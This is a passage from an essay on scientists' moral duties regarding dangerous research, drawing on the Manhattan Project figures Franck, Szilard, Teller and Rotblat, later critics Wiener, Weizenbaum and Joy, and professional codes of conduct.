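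Under Guillemin's distinction, the duty to think about uses still exists but falls on engineers, who would include anyone building a machine to evolve artificial brains. The distinction also does little to exempt physicists, since, as Oppenheimer noted, the physics behind the bomb came directly from their laboratories and journals.

Oppenheimer also said, in a remark people often quote, that scientists who come across something "technically sweet" simply do it, and leave the argument about its use until they have made it work. Taken literally, this describes how scientists behave. Thomas Douglas thinks Oppenheimer also meant that it is acceptable for them to behave this way, because he was answering moral criticism of his work. Even on that reading, Oppenheimer only postpones the argument about what to do with the result. This can leave little time for public debate. The United States tested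 the first atomic bomb in secret, three weeks before it bombed Hiroshima.

Others thought scientists had no choice about what they discovered. George Harrison, the dean of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mocked the idea that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues should have thrown a blanket over their apparatus and sunk the discovery of nuclear energy in Lake Michigan. This objection applies to a duty to stop or conceal research, but not to a duty to speak about it. Harrison himself wanted physicists to explain to the public why suppressing the discovery was impossible.

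### Thomas Douglas on scientific isolationism

Thomas Douglas calls the view behind many of these remarks scientific isolationism, the idea that scientists may choose their work without morally appraising its likely uses. He distinguishes it from scientific libertarianism, the view that the state and other outsiders should leave scientists wide freedom to choose their own aims. Bridgman's argument about freedom mostly supports the libertarian view, which doesn't settle how a scientist should use that freedom, including whether she should publish a dangerous result.

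Douglas begins with the strongest version of isolationism, which holds that nobody, including governments and funders, ever has to assess the uses of scientific knowledge. He compares scientists with manufacturers. Most people think an arms maker should consider what a customer will do with the weapons. They would say the same of a firm whose components mostly go into harmless products, or one whose household cleaning chemicals can also be used to make illegal drugs. These firms sometimes answer that they don't intend misuse and aren't directly responsible for it. That may weaken their obligation, but few people think they have none. Scientific knowledge also has good and bad uses, so anyone who thinks scientists are exempt has to explain why.

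The comparison between scientists and arms makers isn't perfect, because an arms maker can turn away a customer while a scientist who publishes can't choose her readers. This limits what she can do about a danger but gives her more reason to look for one before she publishes.

One possible reason for the exemption is that knowledge is valuable in itself, which Douglas is willing to grant. But this justifies the exemption only if the value of knowledge outweighs the harm from its uses in all but extraordinary cases. Anyone who believed that should also want to fund hospitals, schools and the army only as far as they help science. So the argument fails, though the loss of knowledge still counts against giving up a project.

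The appeal to uncertainty has two forms. On the stronger one, predicting how people will use scientific results is futile. Douglas asks the reader to imagine a result that gives a clear route to a weapon, and evidence that terrorists want to build it. It would be implausible to say that we could infer nothing from these facts about how people are likely to use the result.

The weaker form of the objection is that predictions are possible but not worth the trouble. He takes this more seriously for individual scientists, who would have far less time for research if they had to investigate the uses of every paper. But a specialist agency could do most of the investigating for them, or they could rely on rules of thumb, such as expecting military uses from research with obvious military applications. People also don't accept uncertainty as an excuse in similar cases. A government that lets its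 arms makers sell to rebels in a civil war can't know where the weapons will end up, but few people would allow it to ignore the matter. The objection therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a scientist who sees no sign of danger needn't launch an investigation.

Douglas then considers a more modest version, which exempts only individual researchers and research groups. Its defenders can argue that somebody else would soon produce the same knowledge. The pause in bird flu transmission studies counts against this argument. Researchers voluntarily agreed to it in January 2012 for 60 days, and it lasted about a year, although any of them could have broken it. Even very short delays might add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones.

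The best argument for the modest version is the division of moral labour, the idea that people can achieve moral goals more efficiently by giving different responsibilities to different people or institutions. A doctor does her best for the patient in front of her, while somebody else decides how to share out the health budget. Similarly, regulators could assess the uses of research while scientists pursued the truth within the rules. This would avoid doing the work twice, and regulators could hire experts in security and ethics and assess a whole kind of research at once. This argument defends Bridgman's position better than his own does, because it explains why everyone might be better off if scientists concentrated on science.

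But the arrangement works only if regulators do their part, and in 2014 Douglas found large gaps in their oversight. Committees that reviewed the ethics of research on human subjects examined how scientists did the work, and generally had no instructions to consider whether anyone might misuse the results. Research without human subjects typically got no ethical review at all. Many funders considered a project's likely benefits, but most ignored the risk of misuse. When scientists relied on these bodies to assess that risk, often no one assessed it.

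Douglas thinks that even with ideal regulators, scientists should make at least a quick check when there is a clear and severe risk. Such cases are rare, so the checks would take little effort, and they might prevent something terrible. On this view, scientists may ignore the uses of their work in most cases, as long as the regulators are competent. This permission doesn't help anyone who faces a dual-use problem, because those problems normally arise only when the risk is clear and severe.

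### What life scientists say they are responsible for

Philosophers may have given up on isolationism sooner than working scientists have. Sigl, Felt and Fochler (2020), in *I am Primarily Paid for Publishing…*, studied 112 life scientists at six research institutions in Vienna between 2016 and 2018. They held 11 group discussions of about three hours each, with 97 people ranging from master's students to heads of research groups, and 28 interviews, 13 of them with doctoral students who had already taken part in a discussion. To get people talking, they handed out cards with statements and asked participants to pick one they agreed with and one they disagreed with, and to explain their choices. Participants then did something similar with cards about everyday research decisions and working conditions.

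Most participants thought of responsibility mainly as diligence, meaning well-controlled experiments, reproducible results and honest records. They saw communicating with the public as optional, or as a job for the scientific community as a whole. By communicating, they usually meant teaching people about subjects such as vaccines. They considered an interest in solving social problems a personal matter. One group leader said that global food security motivated part of his research, "but it's not for everybody".

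Sigl and colleagues found that these answers shared a picture in which scientists produce knowledge without interference and other people later discover its uses. One group leader felt "relatively safe" with regard to society, because consequences were often so difficult to anticipate that there was no reason to think about them. But another said he could easily justify his work in funding applications by mentioning cancer, although he was mostly interested in the mechanism. If scientists can predict benefits well enough to ask for money, they can probably start to predict harms too.

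A minority disagreed. When some members of a group argued that science is neutral and only its application is political, a master's student brought up nuclear bombs and told them, "you cannot just wash your hands". The youngest researchers tended to find it more natural to connect research with social concerns, though Sigl and colleagues caution that the difference was only one of degree.

These results are good evidence that some academic scientists hold this view, but they don't show how common it is. The participants all worked in one city, many of them in basic research, and Sigl and coauthors recruited them partly through existing contacts and senior colleagues. They describe majority and minority opinions without giving counts. They also asked about responsibility in general, so a participant who saw communication as optional might have answered differently about a result that could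 kill people.

The interviews are more useful for showing how a duty to start debate would burden scientists. One group leader said that he was paid above all to publish, and that he couldn't pursue the "luxurious question" of whether his research had implications. Many participants blamed short contracts and the pressure to publish. These pressures are a decent excuse for a doctoral student who needs another job in two years, but a much weaker one for a professor with a permanent post.

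### Considering uses without starting a debate

One can accept Douglas's case against isolationism and still deny that scientists have a duty to start public debate. He concludes that scientists must sometimes consider how people will use their work. A scientist can do that, and then decide that the risk is small, consult a safety committee or drop the project, without involving the public.

The division of moral labour is also a much better argument against a duty to start debate than against a duty to consider uses. A researcher can quickly check how a result might be used, and may be the only person who knows enough to do so. A public debate can take years to start, as de Garis found, and journalists, campaigners and members of parliament are usually better at starting one. If every biologist with a worrying result had to campaign about it, a lot of research would go undone and many of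 the campaigns would be bad. But journalists can't report a danger they haven't heard of, so this division of labour still depends on scientists to tell others about the dangers they find.

Uncertainty also matters more here. Douglas requires a check only when the risk is clear and severe, but pioneers often can't see a clear risk early on, when a debate would have to begin.

Even when a scientist clearly ought to speak up, defenders of Bridgman's view can deny that her duty is special. Jalloh gives the example of a drowning child whom only one person is close enough to save. That person must help because everyone has a duty to save drowning children and she happens to be the one who can, not because being closest gives her a special duty. Similarly, anyone who learns of a serious danger that others have missed ought to tell somebody, and scientists are often the ones who learn of it. They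 would have the same duty as other citizens but would have to act on it more often.

This makes Bridgman's disagreement with the atomic scientists, who claimed that special knowledge brings a duty to inform, seem partly a matter of wording. But a duty to inform doesn't include a duty to start debate. Someone who smells gas in the street should ring the gas company. Nobody would expect her to also organise a public meeting about gas, though they might expect more if she had caused the leak.

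## The view that special knowledge brings a duty to inform

By early 1945 many scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, saw a danger that the public didn't know about, and they could go to prison for disclosing it. Some of them decided that their knowledge gave them a duty other citizens didn't have, which was to warn the government first and inform everyone else once the law allowed it.

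One of them was James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the project's laboratory in Chicago. The American Physical Society (APS) quotes a memorandum he wrote that April, in which he warned that the secrecy rules would become intolerable if they set the scientists' "conscience as citizens and human beings" against their oath.

### The Franck Report

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the American government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the news soon reached the Chicago laboratory, where Franck led a committee to study the question. Its seven members finished their report on June 11.

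In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they did not presume to speak with authority on national or international policy. But they felt a duty to speak because events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about. Bridgman could have accepted this, since any citizen with the same knowledge would have the same duty.

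But the Chicago scientists also gave a reason he would have rejected. They wrote that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but no longer could, because their success with nuclear power was so much more dangerous than earlier inventions. This reason applies to people who helped create a danger, whether or not they have special knowledge of it. An army censor who read the files knew about the danger without having helped to create it, while a physicist who did important early work on fission and then left the field had helped to create it without knowing how far the project had got. Both reasons applied to the Chicago scientists, so they never had to say which one mattered.

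The Franck Report argued that the United States couldn't keep its nuclear lead by buying up the world's uranium or by secrecy, since foreign physicists understood the basic facts. It warned that surprise use of the bomb would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American proposal to ban the weapon. It therefore suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the allied nations. If international control looked hopeless, the report added, even a demonstration might be unwise, because delaying the arms race would lengthen the American lead.

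The Chicago scientists' forecasts give some idea of how much people with special knowledge can foresee. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. They were less accurate about the bomb itself, expecting a weapon equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in perhaps ten years. The Nagasaki bomb exploded with about that force within two months. The bomb's designers worked at Los Alamos, and secrecy kept much of what they knew from the scientists in Chicago.

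The committee was also very confident about public opinion, though it was better at predicting what other physicists would do. Polls had shown that Americans disapproved of using poison gas on Japan, even to end the war sooner. Franck and colleagues inferred that once Americans knew what atomic weapons could do, they would certainly support all attempts to make their use impossible. In August 1945, a Gallup poll found that 85% approved of the bombing of Japanese cities, although people could approve of that and still want a ban, and most knew very little about the effects.

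The report went to the government, not the public. There were six copies, and the first page warned readers about the Espionage Act. Military censors later inked out one sentence and changed "a million" to "a thousand" in a description of how many times more destructive the bomb was than a rocket bomb. On June 21 the Interim Committee reconsidered the question and stood by its recommendation.

### Szilard and Teller

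The physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had campaigned in 1939 and 1940 to keep fission research secret from Germany. In July 1945 he circulated a petition to President Truman. The petition stated that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the United States had published its peace terms and given Japan a chance to surrender.

Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, told his colleagues that the American people did not know about the choice facing them, and that this "increases our responsibility in this matter". He reasoned that those who had worked on atomic power were a sample of the population and the only people able to form an opinion and declare it. He added that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, even though protesters risked their lives, and that the scientists would risk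 only the displeasure of their superiors by speaking up.

Szilard's argument implies that scientists have a duty to speak for the public while it can't speak for itself. The argument is weak if it means that a few dozen physicists could say what Americans would have wanted, because the Gallup poll suggests that the physicists were a poor sample of the population. It is stronger if it means only that somebody ought to object and nobody else could. Either way, the duty ends when the public finds out about the technology.

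Szilard's friend Edward Teller, who later did much to develop the hydrogen bomb, refused to sign. Teller (1945) said in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He thought it impossible to outlaw any single weapon. He mainly argued that the "accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in how to use it. He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, who could exercise it only if they knew the facts. He therefore felt entitled to work only for lifting the secrecy, at least on the broad issues.

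Teller thus rejected the idea that inventing something gives the inventor a say over it, but he accepted a duty to inform. He also allowed for a duty to stop. In one transcription of the letter, he says that if Szilard convinced him, he would "quit working" but probably not protest. *Martian perspectives*, by Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, has "keep working" instead. That fits badly with Teller's preceding remark that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work.

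The strangest part of the letter is about how to inform people. Teller hoped that the facts would convince everybody that the next war would be fatal, and wrote that "for this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing". The bombing of Hiroshima did inform the world, but Teller had said that scientists had no special right to influence such decisions, and here he used the duty to inform as an argument for combat use. The demonstration that Franck wanted would also have informed people, though perhaps less vividly.

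Fifty years later, in memoirs that Wellerstein quotes, Teller decided that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about politics to have a valid opinion. He thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the result to Truman. Wellerstein points out that the project's scientists put enormous effort into making the weapon deadlier and none into making a bloodless demonstration practical. Truman could hardly choose an option that nobody had worked out. If scientists have a duty to inform decision-makers, it may sometimes require them to research alternatives.

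The final version of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) had 70 signatures, including his own. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

### What the scientists did once they could speak

A few days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official account of the bomb project. The public already knew about the bomb, then, when scientists at Los Alamos founded an association on August 30. They said that "by virtue of their special knowledge" scientists had, in certain spheres, political and social responsibilities beyond those of other citizens.

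Between June and September, the knowledge the scientists meant had changed from a secret to, mostly, a better understanding of something in every newspaper. They understood, for example, that there was no real defence against the bomb and that other countries would soon have it. Explaining why secrecy won't protect a country for long can take years, much longer than passing on a secret.

The scientists said very little in public for the first two months. Szilard said the War Department had asked them to show "the greatest possible reserve", according to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis on the movement. This changed on October 3, when the War Department released the May-Johnson bill. The scientists thought it would put nuclear research under military control and make wartime secrecy permanent. By October 31, people from all the main laboratories had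 gathered in Washington to found a national federation.

Most leaders of the bomb project did not take part. Drueding lists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and James Conant among those who stayed out, and several of those who did so were advising the government. Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November, only six were 35 or older. So the people who acted on this duty were largely junior scientists, who knew a great deal about the bomb but without whom it would have been delayed very little. This is what one would expect if the duty comes from knowledge. It fits less well with the view that the heaviest duty falls on the leading pioneers, though the leaders may simply have failed in theirs.

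The movement's members spoke at citizens' groups, gave radio interviews, wrote for newspapers and lobbied Congress. Chicago scientists started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. One of its editors, Eugene Rabinowitch, had drafted the Franck Report. The movement's largest attempt at public education was a book of essays, *One World or None*.

Drueding credits the movement with two political victories. The May-Johnson bill was effectively dead by the end of 1945. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a bill much closer to what the scientists wanted, which became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946 and created a civilian commission to run nuclear research. But the scientists had powerful allies, including Truman, who had come to support civilian control by the end of November 1945, so it is hard to say how much the scientists achieved themselves.

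The scientists had taken control of the subject away from the army, but the Act still kept them from discussing much of it publicly. Congress amended McMahon's bill as fear of Soviet spies grew, and opponents portrayed scientists who objected as potential spies. The final law kept most information about making atomic weapons secret unless the commission released it.

The scientists failed to achieve international control, the goal they wanted most. The American plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), would have given an international agency control of the dangerous activities and left other research as free as possible. It required the United States to disclose information that was not generally known. The Truman administration took a modified version to the United Nations, where talks with the Soviet Union deadlocked. Informing American voters could help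 defeat a bill in Congress, but Stalin did not depend on their votes. Drueding describes international control as the goal the scientists least understood how to pursue, and notes that public support at home did not change the views of foreign leaders.

By 1950 lack of money and accusations of communism had largely ended the movement, though the federation and the *Bulletin* survived. Edward Condon, one of the movement's most prominent members, spent years defending himself before a congressional committee that never found him guilty of anything.

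### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

The hydrogen bomb revived the campaign. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto also signed by ten others, including Albert Einstein shortly before his death. The signatories appealed to the public as human beings, but they also relied on special knowledge. They wrote that experts' views on the danger depended on how much the experts knew, not on their politics, and that those who knew most were the gloomiest.

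The manifesto called for scientists to meet, and in 1957 a group from both sides of the Cold War did so in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, helped organise the meetings for decades. Participants came as individuals and spoke in private, so that Soviet and American scientists could talk frankly and then brief their own governments. Although the manifesto was a public appeal, the Pugwash organisation mainly warned the people who could act. It shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

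### Bronowski, Wolpert and Rees

Bronowski thought that the public should decide what to do with inventions, so scientists had to tell them what was possible. In the same 1956 essay, Bronowski praised Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb as "exemplary correctness", because Einstein disclosed the matter to an elected leader and left the decision to him. (It is an odd example of informing the public, who heard nothing about it.)

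Bronowski wanted his generation of scientists to spend most of their time explaining their work, which is far more than most defenders of a duty to inform ask for. He worried especially that people wouldn't grasp scale. When Winston Churchill set up Britain's atomic project, he wrote that he was personally satisfied with the power of existing explosives. Bronowski took this as proof that an intelligent man could fail to understand what it means to multiply an explosion by a million. Publishing the number wouldn't have helped Churchill, because he already had it. On this view, scientists fulfil their duty to inform only when people understand what they have been told.

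In a 2002 essay for the Nobel Prize website, the biologist Lewis Wolpert defended a much smaller duty in reply to Rotblat, who wanted scientists to take an oath to consider the ethical implications of their work before acting. Wolpert argued that scientists share every citizen's responsibility to be honest and do no harm, and have an additional duty to make their work and its possible applications public. He thought experts should not make ethical decisions for everyone else, because their beliefs may not match the public's. In *Is cell science dangerous?* (2007), he attributes the additional duty to inform the public to scientists' access to specialised knowledge.

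In *The Medawar Lecture 1998 Is science dangerous?*, Wolpert (2005) separates science from technology and holds that scientific knowledge is free of moral value. He also says that nobody can predict what scientists will discover or how people will apply it. This conflicts with his view that scientists have a duty to tell the public about the possible applications of their work, because if it were strictly true, no scientist could ever do so.

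Wolpert's own example is cloning. In the 1960s, biologists put nuclei from the cells of older frogs into eggs to see whether genes were lost as an animal develops, and he says it was incidental that the resulting frogs were clones. But the possibility of cloning humans wasn't hard to foresee. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was writing about it by 1966, thirty years before Dolly the sheep was born. Wolpert would do better to say that scientists must publish the applications they can foresee and state honestly how uncertain they are.

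An essay in Physics World objects that many scientists use the distinction between pure and applied science to argue that their only obligation is to make their results known, even though science now affects everyone's life and could end it. Times Higher Education's *Beware the diabolical in the sublime* also argues for heavier duties, especially for Nobel laureates, and quotes the mathematician Michael Atiyah, then president of Pugwash: "If you create something, you should be concerned with the consequences."

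The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, holds a position between Wolpert's and Rotblat's. He often compares scientists with the parents of grown-up children, who can't control what their children do but would be poor parents if they didn't care. He wants scientists to encourage good uses of their work, resist dangerous ones as far as they can, and alert politicians and the public. He cites the atomic scientists as a model. Like Wolpert, he doesn't think scientific expertise gives anyone special authority on ethics or politics. His comparison suggests, however, that the duty comes from creating something rather than from knowing more about it, since parents are responsible for their children because they had them.

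### Where informing ends and advocacy begins

Defenders of the duty to inform need to distinguish telling people what a technology may do from telling them what to do about it. Otherwise experts end up making the decision that, on this view, belongs to the public.

The line between informing and advocating is easy to draw in clear cases. "One bomb could destroy three square miles of a city" is information, and "the United States should not bomb Japan without warning" is advocacy. The Franck Report contains both, but most of its argument lies somewhere between them, in claims such as that surprise use would make other countries distrust American proposals. This is a factual prediction, but physicists have no special knowledge of diplomacy, so a scientist can go beyond her expertise without recommending anything.

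The committee handled one part of this well by saying what would follow if the government hoped for international control and what would follow if it didn't. A general who cared only about keeping the American lead could use the second part of the analysis without sharing Franck's hopes for international control. Such conditional advice lets scientists discuss policy while leaving the choice of aims to others.

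By the late 1940s, according to Drueding, memos in the atomic scientists' movement told members to separate their political opinions explicitly from scientific facts. She sees this as a retreat under anti-communist pressure, because the movement had started from the belief that nobody could separate the politics of the bomb from the physics. The rule may have been a retreat, but it was also sensible, because readers who know which sentences are opinion can disagree with them and still accept the rest.

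Labels don't help with the choice of facts, however. Even if every page of *One World or None* were accurate, its title would still present world unity and extinction as the only options. De Garis's lectures have the same problem. Bronowski went further, writing that the scientist's duty was to inform the public and "to create the public opinion for right policies". If the scientist already knows which policies are right, it isn't clear what is left for the public to decide. He probably assumed, as the Franck committee did, that informed people would agree with him.

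The duty to inform can also require some advocacy. The scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill were lobbying partly against rules that would have stopped them from telling the public anything. Someone who has a duty to inform people may presumably campaign for permission to do it. That would justify Teller's wish to lift the secrecy and much of the campaign against the bill, but not the campaign for international control, which needs some other justification, such as any citizen's right to argue for a policy.

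Scientists who inform the public without advocating may get little credit for their restraint. *The dilemma of raising awareness "responsibly"* describes how climate scientists who speak up may be cast as irresponsible advocates, even though people in high office increasingly treat speaking up as part of a scientist's job. If audiences can't tell informing from advocating, keeping to the distinction protects scientists' credibility less than Wolpert would hope.

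The line is still useful as a rule of honesty. One rough check is whether someone who favoured the opposite policy would accept the account as fair. A general who wanted to use the bomb at once could have accepted Franck's estimate of how long the American lead would last, but probably not his account of public opinion. Scientists who keep to the line may still influence people's decisions, and there would be little point in informing people if that couldn't affect what they decide.

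### What professional codes ask for

Several professional bodies have written a version of this duty into their rules. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM 2018) asks its members to "foster public awareness and understanding of computing, related technologies, and their consequences". The engineers' organisation IEEE asks for something similar and specifically mentions "intelligent systems". In 2005 IAP, a global network of science academies, published principles for scientists writing their own codes on biological weapons. UNESCO's 2017 recommendation on science and scientific researchers mainly addresses governments.

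| | Foster public understanding | Warn of dangers | Start a debate | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Yes | Yes, report signs of harmful risks, normally to those in charge first | No | Can discipline members |
| IEEE | Yes | Yes, promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public or the environment | No | Can discipline members |
| IAP | No | Yes, but to the appropriate people and authorities, about breaches of the ban on biological weapons | No | None, the principles are voluntary |
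| UNESCO | Yes, mainly through governments | Yes, researchers may and should report serious concerns | Asks governments to encourage it | Not legally binding |

The duty to foster understanding applies to every ACM member, whether or not they know about a danger, and is so broad that a programmer could begin to fulfil it by teaching pensioners to recognise fraudulent emails. Communications of the ACM notes that members agree to abide by the code, and ACM describes the code as a basis for remedies when someone violates it. But it seems unlikely that anyone would lose their membership for explaining too little.

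IEEE's rule on disclosure is closer to what the Franck committee had in mind. It clearly covers an engineer who discovers that a brake fails in cold weather. It less clearly covers a research programme that may lead to something dangerous in fifty years, and its requirement to disclose "promptly" is hard to apply to a danger that grows gradually. If it covers such a programme, de Garis complied with it and most of his colleagues did not. IEEE also tells members not to retaliate against people who report violations, which is some help to junior scientists like those who made up the atomic scientists' movement.

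IAP instead directs concerns to the authorities. That makes sense for suspected weapons work, where publicity could help an attacker or ruin an innocent laboratory. IAP also asks scientists to do no harm and to consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, which applies to a biologist worried about her own legal research. But its rule on raising concerns covers only illegal activities, so it doesn't help her decide whom to tell. UNESCO's recommendation is the only one of the four that mentions democratic debate about how people produce and use scientific knowledge, and it gives states the job of encouraging that debate.

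## The view that a scientist who sees the danger should stop

A programmer can meet the ACM's demand for public understanding and still keep building what worries her, as de Garis did. Other scientists thought that someone who sees a serious danger in her own work should stop doing it. They disagreed about how much work to give up, and some doubted that stopping would do any good.

### Wiener's refusal

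Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, an aircraft company engineer working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply.

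In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect American ones. He also thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

He knew that his refusal wouldn't stop the engineer, who could ask the government for the paper. He called it a protest "pro forma", but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue, and he sent the letter to other scientists so that they could make up their own minds. Nearly all the value of his refusal came from the publicity, because if he had just ignored the request, nobody else would have heard about his objection.

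The socialist writer James Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, thought the gesture honourable but of limited use. He thought Wiener's critics were more consistent than Wiener, though their moral standards were lower. Wiener's position does look inconsistent with what he wrote about cybernetics in the same year. He expected automatic factories to leave the average worker with nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy. Yet Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, rejected suppressing the work because that would only hand it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought the best he and his colleagues could do was to help a large public understand what was coming, and to keep their own research as far as possible from war and exploitation.

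*Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006) describes how Wiener reached this view. He first thought he could destroy his work or keep it to himself, then concluded that others would soon get the same results and might care less about the consequences. He left computing, which depended mostly on military money, to design artificial limbs. He also discussed a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists with Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, but the plan came to nothing.

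If others would build both missiles and automatic factories anyway, Wiener needed a reason to withhold help with missiles but publicise the factories. He could answer that he saw no good use for missiles, whereas machines might free people from menial work. A duty to stop is much easier to defend when the work has only one use.

### Work that nobody should do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements into questions. According to RAND's review, *A Computer and Its Man*, the two main claims of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) are that computers ought not to do certain things and that scientists ought not to do certain kinds of research. The first claim would still allow people to build a program that could judge law cases, as long as no court used it.

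Stephen Downes, who writes about education, quotes Weizenbaum's criteria for rejecting a project. Weizenbaum objected to projects that should disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, and to those with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. According to lecture slides on the book, the University of St Andrews' *And finally …*, his reasons were that a speech recognition system might cost more than even a large hospital could afford, that the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and that listening machines might monitor phone calls.

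Weizenbaum was right to worry about surveillance but wrong about the cost of speech recognition. Ordinary phones now recognise speech, which helps people who are deaf or can't type. His criterion is also too broad. Weizenbaum had written earlier, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), that nobody in the mid-17th century could have foreseen how the microscope would change people's idea of themselves. The microscope would therefore count as a project with irreversible and unforeseeable effects, yet few people would want its inventors to have stopped. Scientists have to weigh the likely benefits too, and he expected speech recognition to have hardly any.

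The essay gives a better reason to consider refusing. Weizenbaum complained that people who see a threat in large data banks let technologists choose the questions. The technologists ask how to make the data banks safe, when a simpler person would ask whether anybody needs them. A scientist who is willing to stop can at least take the second question seriously.

Weizenbaum was less clear about to whom his judgments applied. Downes quotes his admission that they had no moral force except on himself. If so, he would have no grounds for criticising colleagues who built speech recognisers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, found this sort of inconsistency exasperating. In a draft review preserved in the SAILDART archive (1976), he complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them.

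In a 2000 essay for *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems asked whole fields to stop. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics shared a new danger because their products might copy themselves. He also warned that a small group might misuse them without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Under his proposal, inspectors would verify compliance and scientists would adopt a strict ethical code.

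One person can't relinquish a field, so Joy's proposal depends on agreement among scientists, as when biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to find work that needs no rare materials or large factories. Joy continued to write software because he believed it made the world safer, but he said he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite.

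### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who did stop working on the atomic bomb, told his story to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). In early 1939, as a young physicist in Poland, he found that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, and realised that this might make a bomb possible. That August he asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on one. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with his calculations and wouldn't tell him what to do, but said he would not do it himself.

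Germany invaded Poland days later, when Rotblat was already back in Liverpool. He feared that German scientists would build a bomb, and he persuaded himself that the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. He proposed research on a bomb to James Chadwick, the head of his department, and in January 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos.

In March General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house and said the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because the Soviet Union was an ally and was doing most of the fighting on land. The physicist Niels Bohr also told him he expected a nuclear arms race after the war. In October, Chadwick passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

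The security officers responded with a thick file that accused Rotblat of spying. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that they believed he planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a security rule by visiting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission. But the agents had invented conversations on specific dates, which he could easily disprove. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Before he sailed on Christmas Eve, Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He was worried about her, but that wasn't his reason for leaving.

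In *Retrospective*, John Holdren calls his friend Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Many others had joined out of the same fear of Germany. Rotblat reports that most of those who stayed were curious whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about its use should wait until after the test. Some wanted to end the war with Japan first, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

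Nothing suggests that Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos delayed the bomb, which his former colleagues tested seven months later. It could not influence them either, because he kept his reasons private and they thought he had gone home for his wife's sake. In the same period, Szilard and the Franck committee warned the government without resigning.

After the war Rotblat spoke a great deal, but for decades he was reluctant to discuss his own resignation and said little about it. He moved into medical physics, helped found an association of British atomic scientists, and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition that explained the good and bad sides of nuclear energy. Through this work he came to know Bertrand Russell and helped to start the Pugwash meetings. He wrote about his resignation only when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked him to and Holdren, a member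 of its board, agreed to do him a favour in return. According to its heading, *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) explains his decision "for the first time".

So Rotblat campaigned against nuclear weapons for about forty years without using his most persuasive evidence, that he had given up work on them himself. Because he waited so long to tell the story, it also depends heavily on his memory. The October date surprised Sherwin, because the Allied mission didn't find direct evidence of Germany's failure until later in the year. Rotblat was certain of the date and pointed out that Chadwick often saw intelligence before others did.

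### An oath for scientists

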